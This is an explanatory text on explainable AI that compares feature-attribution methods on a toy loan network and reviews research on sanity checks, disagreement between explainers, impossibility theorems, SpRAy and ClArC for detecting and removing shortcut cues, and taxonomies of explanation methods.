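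In a toy task, the researcher knows which features a correct explanation should identify, because the model can succeed only by using them. But a method that works on a small artificial problem may fail on a large network.

Axioms are conditions that a method should always meet. One is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference from the baseline. Failing an axiom can rule a method out without any experiment, but meeting one doesn't show that its explanations are true of the model. For example, giving all of Ada's 2 points to her savings would satisfy completeness even if other inputs contributed to them.

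### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to check explanations without knowing the correct one. If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, in 17 steps for the largest network. After each step they compared the new heatmaps with the originals. In a second check, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of those labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images.

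When the researchers randomised the model's layers, the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so these passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. Results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were mixed. After several layers had been randomised, a viewer could still make out the bird, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. When the ranking also took account of the scores' signs, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost at once. These two methods multiply by the input, so the shapes in the picture stay visible whatever the weights are.

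The same thing happens in the loan network, whose output weights are 1 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. If a tester changes them to 0.5 and −2, integrated gradients gives Ada −0.33 for income and −0.17 for savings, instead of 1.33 and 0.67. Income still counts twice as much as savings if the signs are ignored, but both features now count against Ada instead of for her.

Several replies criticised the design of the checks. According to Binder and colleagues, two of the inventors of integrated gradients found that the method passes if the test keeps the signs of the scores. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient times input and LRP pass by comparing the scores for all possible labels instead of using only those for the chosen label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how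 the tester randomises the weights.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test images were the problem. If a photograph contains one centred object, even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so a correct heatmap would look much the same before and after randomisation. They paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random one. It therefore passed the test, as did the plain gradient. The evidence is mainly a set of example heatmaps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned.

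Binder and colleagues noticed that randomisation and removal tests ranked methods in nearly opposite ways. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed relatively little under randomisation. Yet they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured the fall in the output. Binder and colleagues give two reasons:

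- The usual measure of similarity rewards noise. Two unrelated random patterns have almost no similarity, so a method that returned random numbers would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy.
- Randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the plain surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake matter. In the loan network, integrated gradients would give Ada's income twice the score of her savings for almost any output weights, because h₁ and h₂ treat the two features alike. A faithful explanation should keep that pattern.

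The paper's authors include Samek, Müller and other developers of LRP, who had an interest in the result, but the point about noise is proved mathematically and doesn't depend on who made it. They accept that an explanation should change when the model does, and recommend using the check only as pass or fail. This seems right, since a bigger change doesn't mean the explanation is better. The check is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model, but reported absolute correlations, which leave out some information about signs.

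### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about applying several explanation methods to the same prediction. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. All but one said scores weren't comparable between methods. They Instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

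The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

and stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) in several cases. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of only 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

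Feature agreement can look better than it is. The data on defendants had seven features and the researchers compared lists of the top five, so any two lists had to share at least three. Two random lists would have an average agreement of 0.71.

On the same data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure the effect of small changes in a feature. Gradient times input also multiplies by the feature's value, and integrated gradients multiplies by its distance from the baseline. This suggests that some of the disagreement arose because the methods measure different things.

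Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and practitioners five pairs of explanations each and asked which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. People chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. In 23% of cases they said that LIME or SHAP was the usual choice for data in tables. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity.

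Choosing by intuition is especially risky because it would lead someone to reject the explanation that exposes a Clever Hans predictor, a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Agreement between methods doesn't prove an explanation right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explainers agree more, but takes no position on whether the explanations are right. People can also deliberately build models that mislead some explainers.

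### Ada's attributions side by side

The table lists Ada's scores from the earlier sections. Her income is 2 and her savings are 1. The baseline is no income and no savings unless a row states otherwise.

| Method | Income | Savings | Assumption behind the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Only a very small change matters |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Small changes near Ada matter too |
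| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | One feature disappears and the other stays |
| LIME-style fit, equal weights | 1.5 | 0.5 | All combinations of features count equally |
| LIME-style fit, closer copies count more | 1.33 | 0.33 | Losing both features counts for less |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | Features arrive one at a time, in every order |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | Features rise together in a straight line |
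| Either of the last two, typical applicant as baseline | 0 | 0 | The comparison is with income 1 and savings 1 |
| SHAP, marginal | 0.75 | 0.25 | Missing values come from all applicants |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | Missing values come only from matching applicants |
| LRP, bias keeps its share | 0 | 0 | The bias can receive credit |
| LRP, bias shared equally | 1 | 1 | The inputs split the bias's share equally |
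| LRP, bias left out | 1.33 | 0.67 | Credit follows the size of each contribution |
| DeepLIFT | 1.33 | 0.67 | Each neuron has one average slope from the baseline |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | Negative signals don't count |

The two SHAP rows use a population in which half the applicants are like Ada and half have nothing.

Most of these differences arise because the methods measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of slightly more income, which is zero for her. Occlusion measures the effect of having no income, which would lose her 1 point. Both results follow from the formula. Changing the baseline also changes what is measured. Replacing the empty baseline with the typical applicant switches Ben's most important feature from income to savings. Krishna and colleagues' measures would count this as a serious disagreement, yet both explanations are accurate.

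Shapley values and integrated gradients are harder to reconcile in this way. They differ only in whether features are introduced one at a time or all together. Neither Ada nor the bank is likely to care about that, so the choice between them is a convention. The differences between the LRP rows depend on how the network is built and don't correspond to any question about the loan decision.

Some results are wrong because the method didn't compute what it was meant to. For example, integrated gradients with too few steps gives values that add up to less than they should. Guided backpropagation's values of 1 and 1 are wrong if someone reads them as gradients, since both gradients are 0. They aren't shares of the score either, because Ben gets the same values with half the score.

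Two explanations conflict only if they answer the same question, with the same baseline and the same treatment of missing features, so disagreement alone is not evidence of error.

### What complete and linear attributions cannot show

An accurate attribution can still mislead someone who uses it to answer a different question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) gives the example of a study of cancer trials, which concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry requirements had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The paper's theorem shows that this kind of inference is not safe in general.

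The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
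- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and are made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size, with neurons like h₁ and h₂, satisfy this.

Suppose that someone must decide from an attribution alone whether a model's score rises or falls as income increases. Let p be the chance of a correct answer for the least favourable rising model, and q the chance for the least favourable falling one. Then

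p + q ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin.

For example, suppose three models use income as their only feature, the baseline income is 0 and an applicant's income is 1. The first model's score equals income. The second model's score rises twice as fast but levels off at a score of 1. The third model's score climbs to 1.5 at an income of 0.5, then falls to 1 at an income of 1. All three models give the baseline a score of 0 and the applicant a score of 1, so any complete method gives income an attribution of 1. But a little more income would raise the applicant's score under the first model, leave it unchanged under the second and lower it under the third.

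This is a worst-case result, and a network trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained 10 networks on each of eight datasets, five of ordinary features and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the actual change in the output with the change inferred from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the ordinary features, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

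Some cases escape the theorem. If the model is linear, most attribution methods identify its behaviour correctly. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient is completely reliable. It is also possible to skip attribution and query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. With n randomly chosen queries, the chance of detecting it is at least

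1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries on one feature are enough for a 92% chance. Testing 10 features together takes about 20,000, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Answering Ben's question about savings takes only a few queries, which the search for a counterfactual explanation already includes.

Ada's Shapley values still divide her 2 points as defined, so the theorem doesn't make them false. But they can't show whether more income would help her.

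*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit for features that are strongly correlated. Training may then produce equally good models in which the features have opposite orders of importance. No method can give a ranking that is both true of each model and the same for all of them, unless it sometimes leaves two features unranked. A bank that retrains its network could therefore give Ben a different main reason for his refusal, with each reason true of the network in use at the time. The proof is four lines long, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it.

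### Explanations of cancer classifiers

In August 2026, Yesil Science's news item *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* reported that tools for explaining cancer diagnoses "cannot agree on what matters most". The study behind it, da Silva's *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (2026), has a milder result. It applied versions of LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP to three networks that detect breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. One test measured the explanations' overlap with areas that pathologists had marked, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other was a removal test.

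| Method | Overlap with pathologists' markings (best network) | AOPC (average of three networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ (a refined Grad-CAM) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME with square patches | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Grad-CAM++ ranked first for overlap and SHAP first in the removal test, which is the trade-off in the headline. But Grad-CAM++ also ranked second in the removal test, and its lead over SHAP for overlap was not statistically significant. The methods also produced fairly similar heatmaps, with pairs scoring between 0.52 and 0.71 on the Dice scale, where 1 means identical areas. The two tests also measure different things, since a heatmap can correctly show what a network relies on even when the network relies on the wrong part of the image.

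More accurate networks had heatmaps that overlapped more with the pathologists' markings (correlation 0.81). Da Silva takes this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned medically relevant features. The evidence is weak because the 15 data points came from only three networks, and in the bone-tumour study the most accurate network had the least overlap.

Da Silva suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two of the three most similar methods highlight. This would filter out some quirks of individual methods but could hide a cue that only one method detects. The study used small image patches, whereas many clinical models combine thousands of patches from one slide. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for testing heatmaps of those models. They say the validity of these heatmaps "has barely been investigated".

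## Meta-explanations: patterns across many explanations, from 2019

Even an accurate heatmap describes only one prediction, and a person can study dozens of heatmaps but not ten thousand. Looking at a small sample is risky because a model may rely on an accidental cue that appears in only some images. If a fifth of the images in a class contain the cue, five randomly chosen heatmaps have a one-in-three chance of missing it. If only 2% contain it, even 50 heatmaps have about a 36% chance of missing it.

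In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) proposed *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which automatically groups similar heatmaps so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group. Samek and Müller, who were part of the team, class the result as a meta-explanation in their framework.

### How the clustering works

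SpRAy normally takes all the images of one class, such as "horse", and works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as a 20 × 20 grid, by adding up the relevance in each square. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a graph that links each heatmap to the few others most like it.
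4. Calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links, and use them to estimate the number of clusters.
5. Use the matrix's eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a cluster.
6. Look at examples from each cluster and work out what they have in common.

The matrix in step 4 is

L = D − W

where W has a 1 for each pair of linked heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and D lists how many links each heatmap has. Suppose we give each heatmap a number, and call the list of numbers v. Then

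vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the linked pairs. This total is zero only if linked heatmaps have equal numbers. If the graph consists of two separate groups, each group can have its own number and the total will still be zero. L therefore has one eigenvalue of zero for every separate group. Real groups usually have some links between them, which makes these eigenvalues small instead of zero. A sudden jump to larger values, called an *eigengap*, shows where to stop counting.

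The loan network makes a small example. Here are Ada, Ben and three other applicants, with the gradient as the explanation.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Total | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Cara | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | (1, 1) |
| Dan | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | (1, 1) |
| Eve | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | (0, 0) |
| Ada | 2 | 1 | 3 | (0, 0) |

If we link applicants who have the same gradient, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. The two zeros followed by a jump to 2 indicate two clusters. The bank's developer learns from this that the network behaves in two different ways, which no single gradient could show, and that it treats income and savings alike in both. She still has to work out that the dividing line is a total of 2. Clustering the applications instead of the explanations would not help her, because Dan and Eve have almost the same income and savings.

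The result also depends on which explanations she uses, because SpRAy can separate two strategies only if their explanations differ. With no income and no savings as the baseline, integrated gradients gives Dan 1 and 0.9, and Eve 1.05 and 0.95. These values change smoothly as the total passes 2, so even with many applicants the clustering would find no gap at the cap.

### A tag on horses and a border around aeroplanes

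Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two image classifiers on the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of a picture. The network scored 81.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy for "horse" and the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5, so these results gave no reason to suspect that they worked differently.

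The photographs of horses formed a single cluster, and so did the neural network's heatmaps. But the eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps pointed to several clusters, and the researchers identified four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in upright photographs
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding
- detecting a source tag in wide photographs

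The tag was the copyright watermark that made this model a Clever Hans predictor, and it appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. To test whether the classifier relied on the tag, the researchers edited it out of a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

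Researchers had already found the watermark by inspecting heatmaps one at a time, so this result shows that SpRAy can recover a known fault. SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network that manual inspection of all 20 classes had missed, which is stronger evidence for the method. The network requires square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips. SpRAy found a small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps with high relevance along the top and bottom borders.

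The researchers tested this cue by changing the padding. Random noise in the borders lowered the "aeroplane" score most. Mirroring or cropping the picture also lowered the score, while sky-blue padding had a smaller effect. In photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue borders raised the score, especially at the top and bottom. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves.

A separate cluster can reflect a stage of a good strategy rather than a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues also analysed a network that played Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. One cluster of heatmaps came from early in the game, when most of the wall was intact. Another came from near the end, after the network had opened a tunnel and got the ball above the wall.

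### From 20 classes to 1,000

A person can compare the eigenvalues for 20 classes by eye, but ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, has 1,000 classes. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore ranked the classes by a *separability score*, which is high when a class's clusters are far apart relative to the spread within each cluster. A person can then inspect the highest-scoring classes first.

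To check the ranking, the researchers looked for suspicious cues in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. Higher scores predicted cues well among the top 20, but little better than chance in the other two groups. Some of the lowest-scoring classes also contained cues, so a low score doesn't show that a class is free of them. The comparison also depended on the researchers' judgement of what counted as suspicious.

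The cues included a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, Chinese characters across pictures of cartons, and the heads of mannequins wearing stoles. The highest-scoring class was "laptop", which contained many copies of almost the same image.

In a more controlled test, Anders and colleagues coloured a fifth of the examples of one handwritten digit and trained a network on the result, repeating this for each of the ten digits. SpRAy revealed most of the colour cues that the networks had learned. It missed the cue for the digit 8, although the network often mistook other digits for an 8 when they were given the same colour. For the digit 1, the clusters were well separated, but the colour caused comparatively few misclassifications. The separation between clusters therefore does not measure how much harm a cue does.

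Another experiment shows why the researchers clustered explanations instead of looking for unusual activations. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in one dataset. In a second version, they put the patch on a tenth of all the pictures and relabelled those pictures as aeroplanes. A method that looks for outliers in a network's activations found the relabelled pictures perfectly, but did no better than chance on the real aeroplanes with patches. An accidental cue usually appears alongside the real object, so the image as a whole may not be unusual.

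Anders and colleagues also clustered relevance scores from inside the network. This can separate cues that occupy the same part of a picture, such as the colour and texture of a background, because they may involve different internal units. A simple cue, such as the grey border on pictures of mountain bikes, separated best in the input. For swimming trunks, the clearest clusters came from an intermediate layer. The two most distinct contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third showed that the network was responding to men's bare chests. A program that flagged just the most distinct cluster would have missed this problem, and no program could have determined that a bare chest should not count as evidence of swimming trunks.

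### SemanticLens: searching the network's units

SpRAy finds groups of predictions, but leaves people to describe them. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, instead describe the network's individual units and make them searchable. For each neuron, they collect the images that activate it most and use Concept Relevance Propagation to crop out parts that don't matter to it. They then pass the crops through a second model, such as CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space. The average becomes the neuron's description:

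ϑₖ = (1/m) Σ F(x)

where F is the second model and the sum runs over the m crops for neuron k. On ImageNet, 30 crops were enough to give a stable average.

A developer can now type "watermark" and find the neurons whose vectors are closest in direction to the word's. Relevance scores show which of those neurons contributed to a given prediction, and the stored crops identify the images that activate them. She can also list acceptable and suspect concepts, and the program then sorts the neurons into valid, spurious and unexpected. TCAV can test only concepts a user has thought of, whereas this audit also shows how much of the network matches none of the listed concepts. Dreyer and colleagues used it to compare a skin-cancer classifier with the ABCDE rule, a checklist for recognising melanoma.

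The descriptions depend on what the second model can recognise. If CLIP doesn't distinguish two kinds of tissue, a search can't distinguish the neurons that respond to them. Averaging can also mislead when a neuron responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, because the average may not be close to either. Dreyer and colleagues provide a measure for spotting such neurons and note that the method also works on the units of a sparse autoencoder.

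### Removing a cue

The simplest way to stop a model from using a watermark is to delete every image that contains it and retrain, but this also discards good pictures of horses. Anders and colleagues proposed two alternatives, which they call *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC).

The first, A-ClArC, adds the cue to images from every class and continues training. A watermark that appears on cars and boats as well as horses no longer helps to identify a horse. In the experiment with coloured digits, all the networks initially scored about 99% on a normal test set, but some fell to 10% when every test digit had the cue's colour. After the further training, they did almost as well on the coloured digits as on the normal ones.

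On ImageNet, adding the cue to the images clearly helped with the Chinese characters and a jigsaw-puzzle pattern, but made little difference to the garbage-truck watermark. Adding it to the network's activations seemed to work much better. But the researchers tested that version by adding the same estimated direction to the activations again, so the test shows only that the network had learned to ignore that direction. The direction may not have captured the whole cue, and for the ocarina class, the heatmaps suggested that it missed part of it.

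The second method, P-ClArC, can correct a network without retraining it. It finds a direction v in the activations that represents the cue, and replaces the amount of that direction with a typical amount for images without the cue:

h(a) = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

where a holds the activations for an image, v has length 1, and z is the average activation for images without the cue. Everything at right angles to v stays the same. The method therefore assumes that whatever else the network needs lies at right angles to the cue.

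Suppose the bank's developer decides the cap on the loan score is an accident and wants to remove it. Ada's activations are (3, 1) and Ben's are (1, 0). If the developer uses v = (0, 1), the direction of h₂ alone, and takes Ben as the typical applicant below the cap, Ada's activations become (3, 0) and her score rises from 2 to 3, as intended. But if the developer estimates v from the difference between Ada's and Ben's activations, (2, 1), Ada's activations become (1, 0) and her score falls to 1, the same as Ben's. The estimated direction included the real difference in their finances, so the correction removed that too.

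### A harder test in 2026

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested both steps, finding the cue and correcting the model, under deliberately difficult conditions. They used five image tasks, each with one known cue:

- Squares: judge the brightness of a small square, with the background brightness as the cue.
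- Smiling: recognise a smile, with the darkness of an added watermark as the cue.
- Blond: recognise blond hair, with the person's gender as the cue.
- Camelyon17: detect breast cancer in tissue images, with the colour cast from each hospital as the cue.
- Follicles: judge the maturity of an ovarian follicle, with its size as the cue.

They made two versions of every task except Follicles, giving nine datasets in total. In the symmetric versions, the cue matched the correct answer in 98% of images. In the asymmetric versions, this held for only one of the two classes. Each of these versions had 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing between trained models. The rarest groups, such as smiling people with a faint watermark, each had eight training images and two validation images. They left Follicles, a real dataset of 1,507 images, unchanged.

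Ordinary accuracy was misleading. On the symmetric version of Squares, the uncorrected network got 97.5% of the validation images right, but only 51.1% of a test set in which the cue didn't help. Delzer and Bender therefore measured *average group accuracy*, calculating accuracy separately for each class with and without the cue and averaging the four results.

Most correction methods require labels showing which training images contain the cue, so the researchers tried to get these labels from SpRAy. They obtained usable ones for only five of the nine versions. On Squares, the labels were almost perfect. On Blond, where gender involves many features of a face, they got nothing usable. In one version of Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that should have had 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there.

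Standard clustering programs almost never produced good labels from SpRAy's output. Delzer and Bender had to plot the heatmaps as points on a screen, draw the clusters by hand, and try many settings and network layers. They knew what cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have reached the same results. Some heatmaps that were easy to read produced poor clusters, while less readable ones from Squares often worked well. For the clustering to work, the heatmaps had to be similar within each group and different between groups, and eight images may be too few to form a recognisable pattern.

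SpRAy also found patterns the researchers hadn't planned. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar across the picture, and faces by the colour of the background. This is a failure if the task is to label a chosen cue, but both patterns may have been real accidental cues, and SpRAy was originally meant to find unknown cues. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using SpRAy as an automatic labeller than against using it to look for problems.

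Delzer and Bender compared five corrections:

- DFR retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- Group DRO trains the whole network and gives more weight to groups on which it does badly.
- P-ClArC works as described above, here with some further training.
- RR-ClArC trains the network with a penalty for responding to the cue's direction.
- CFKD generates altered images that change the network's decision, and asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the image joins the training data with its original label.

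The table shows average group accuracy for six of the nine versions. All methods except CFKD had the true labels for the cue.

| Method | Squares, symmetric | Smiling, symmetric | Blond, symmetric | Camelyon17, symmetric | Camelyon17, asymmetric | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| DFR | 52.1% | 57.5% | 73.1% | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
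| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% | 65.9% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine versions and doesn't need labels for the cue. However, Bender is one of its inventors, and the teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, not a human expert. The teacher therefore supplied information that the biased training images didn't contain. CFKD also took the most computation, and the researchers couldn't explain why it failed on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17. DFR was at a disadvantage because its inventors recommend using images that the network hasn't seen, and there were none to spare.

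Replacing the true labels with SpRAy's usually made the corrections less effective. RR-ClArC's accuracy on Follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no correction. P-ClArC still improved on the uncorrected network in all five versions that had usable labels.

Even with true labels, it was hard to choose the best corrected model. P-ClArC can act at any layer, and the researchers chose the layer by its results on the validation images. In the asymmetric version of Blond, layer 1 did best on those images, but layer 6 did best on the test set. The validation images included only two blond men, so classifying one more of them correctly raised that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

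## Classifications of explanations since 2019

The 2019 framework classifies both clustering heatmaps and testing a network for a concept such as stripes as meta-explanations, although the two procedures are very different. Many other researchers have divided the field differently. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 50 surveys before proposing their own classification.

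In 2022 Timo Speith reviewed taxonomies of explanation methods and found that they use different criteria. Some sort methods by how they work, some by the kind of result they produce, and some by general properties, such as whether a method covers one case or all, while others mix these approaches. Two taxonomies can therefore put the same method under different headings without contradicting each other on any fact.

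### Five methods under six schemes

The differences are easiest to see with five methods that have little in common: LIME's local surrogate, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), TCAV's test for a concept, counterfactual explanations, and influence functions, which score training examples.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) covers about 400 publications. It first separates transparent models, which people can understand directly, from models that need post-hoc explanations. This division classifies models more than explanations. The loan network would count as transparent because anyone can work through it by hand, while all five methods would count as post hoc. The paper divides post-hoc explanations into text, visualisations, local explanations, examples, simplifications and feature relevance. These classes overlap, and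 LIME belongs to two.

Schwalbe and Finzel describe each method by a list of traits instead of assigning it to one class. The traits include locality and portability (whether the method works without access to the model's internals). According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025), the full list covers the problem to be solved, the component that produces the explanation, and the measures for evaluating it.

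Three later schemes start from different questions:

- Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether a method gives credit to input features, training data or parts of the model.
- Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, ask who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. For the "what", they sort methods by scope, access, cost and focus. A behavioural focus relates inputs to outputs, and a mechanistic one describes the model's internal workings.
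- Zhong proposes a General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE), which breaks a method into steps and records the evidence that each step supplies.

The table applies each scheme's definitions where the scheme doesn't mention the method itself.

| Scheme | LIME | LRP | TCAV | Counterfactual explanation | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and Müller | One prediction; surrogate | One prediction; propagation | Overall behaviour; meta-explanation | One prediction; local perturbation | Influential examples; no method family |
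| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Simplification and local explanation | Feature relevance | Feature relevance, if a concept counts as a feature | Local explanation | Feature relevance |
| Schwalbe and Finzel (two traits) | Local; portable | Local; needs internals | Global; needs internals | Local; portable | Local; needs internals |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input features; linear approximation | Input features; gradient | Component, if a direction counts as one; gradient | No place | Training data; gradient |
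| Dhar and colleagues | Local; behavioural; any model | Local; behavioural; needs internals | Nearest to probing: global; behavioural; needs internals | Local; behavioural; any model | No place |
| Zhong | Model fitted to queried outputs | Calculation using the network's structure | Test of influence, plus the concept's meaning | Search, plus permitted changes and a check of the output | Calculation from training data |

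LIME and counterfactual explanations have the same labels in two of the rows, but Ben learned different things from them. LIME's on/off version gave his savings a weight of 0, while the counterfactual showed that savings of 0.5 would have got him the loan. A reader therefore can't tell from scope and access alone which question a method answers. The 2019 framework is somewhat better here because its "role" category separates explaining a score from comparing two outcomes.

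Some conflicts between schemes come from mistakes or loose wording. In *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI*, Emamirad, Omran and colleagues (2023) equate "local" with "model-specific" and "global" with "model-agnostic". But LIME explains single predictions and works on any model, so it is both local and model-agnostic. Their comparison of 15 earlier surveys is more useful, and it found that only two considered what end users need and already know.

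Other placements are a matter of convenience. Innani and colleagues group attention weights with methods that work backwards from the output, although a model computes attention while producing the output. They also put LIME and SHAP in different families, even though Kernel SHAP differs from LIME mainly in how it weights the altered copies of the input. Dhar and colleagues list SHAP once as a global method and once as a local surrogate. Both labels can be right, because an analyst can combine SHAP's scores for single cases into a global explanation.

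Paterakis and colleagues argue that most of these schemes cover too little of the process. They divide explanations among six parts of a project: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, its quality, and communication with the user. Most research deals only with the output. With the loan network, for example, Ben could not learn from any of the five methods why the bank set its threshold at 1.5 instead of 1.

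### Where the 2019 framework strains

Samek and Müller put SmoothGrad with the surrogates but accepted that it could also be a gradient method. There is a mathematical reason for the ambiguity. Suppose someone makes many noisy copies of Ada's application and fits a linear model to their scores. If the noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ and independent for each feature, the slope for feature i is

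slopeᵢ = average of [f(x + noise) · noiseᵢ] / σ²

With enough copies, integration by parts shows that this equals

average of ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + noise)

which is SmoothGrad. With σ = 0.5, both calculations give Ada's income and savings 0.08 each. The first calculation fits a surrogate and the second averages gradients, but nobody could tell from the scores which one produced them.

Zhang and colleagues cite work by Tessa Han and others showing that eight attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, the gradient and integrated gradients, all fit a simple model to the complex one near a chosen input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the fit. The 2019 framework puts them in at least two families. These families still partly reflect how people usually carry out a method, but they don't mark deep differences between the resulting explanations.

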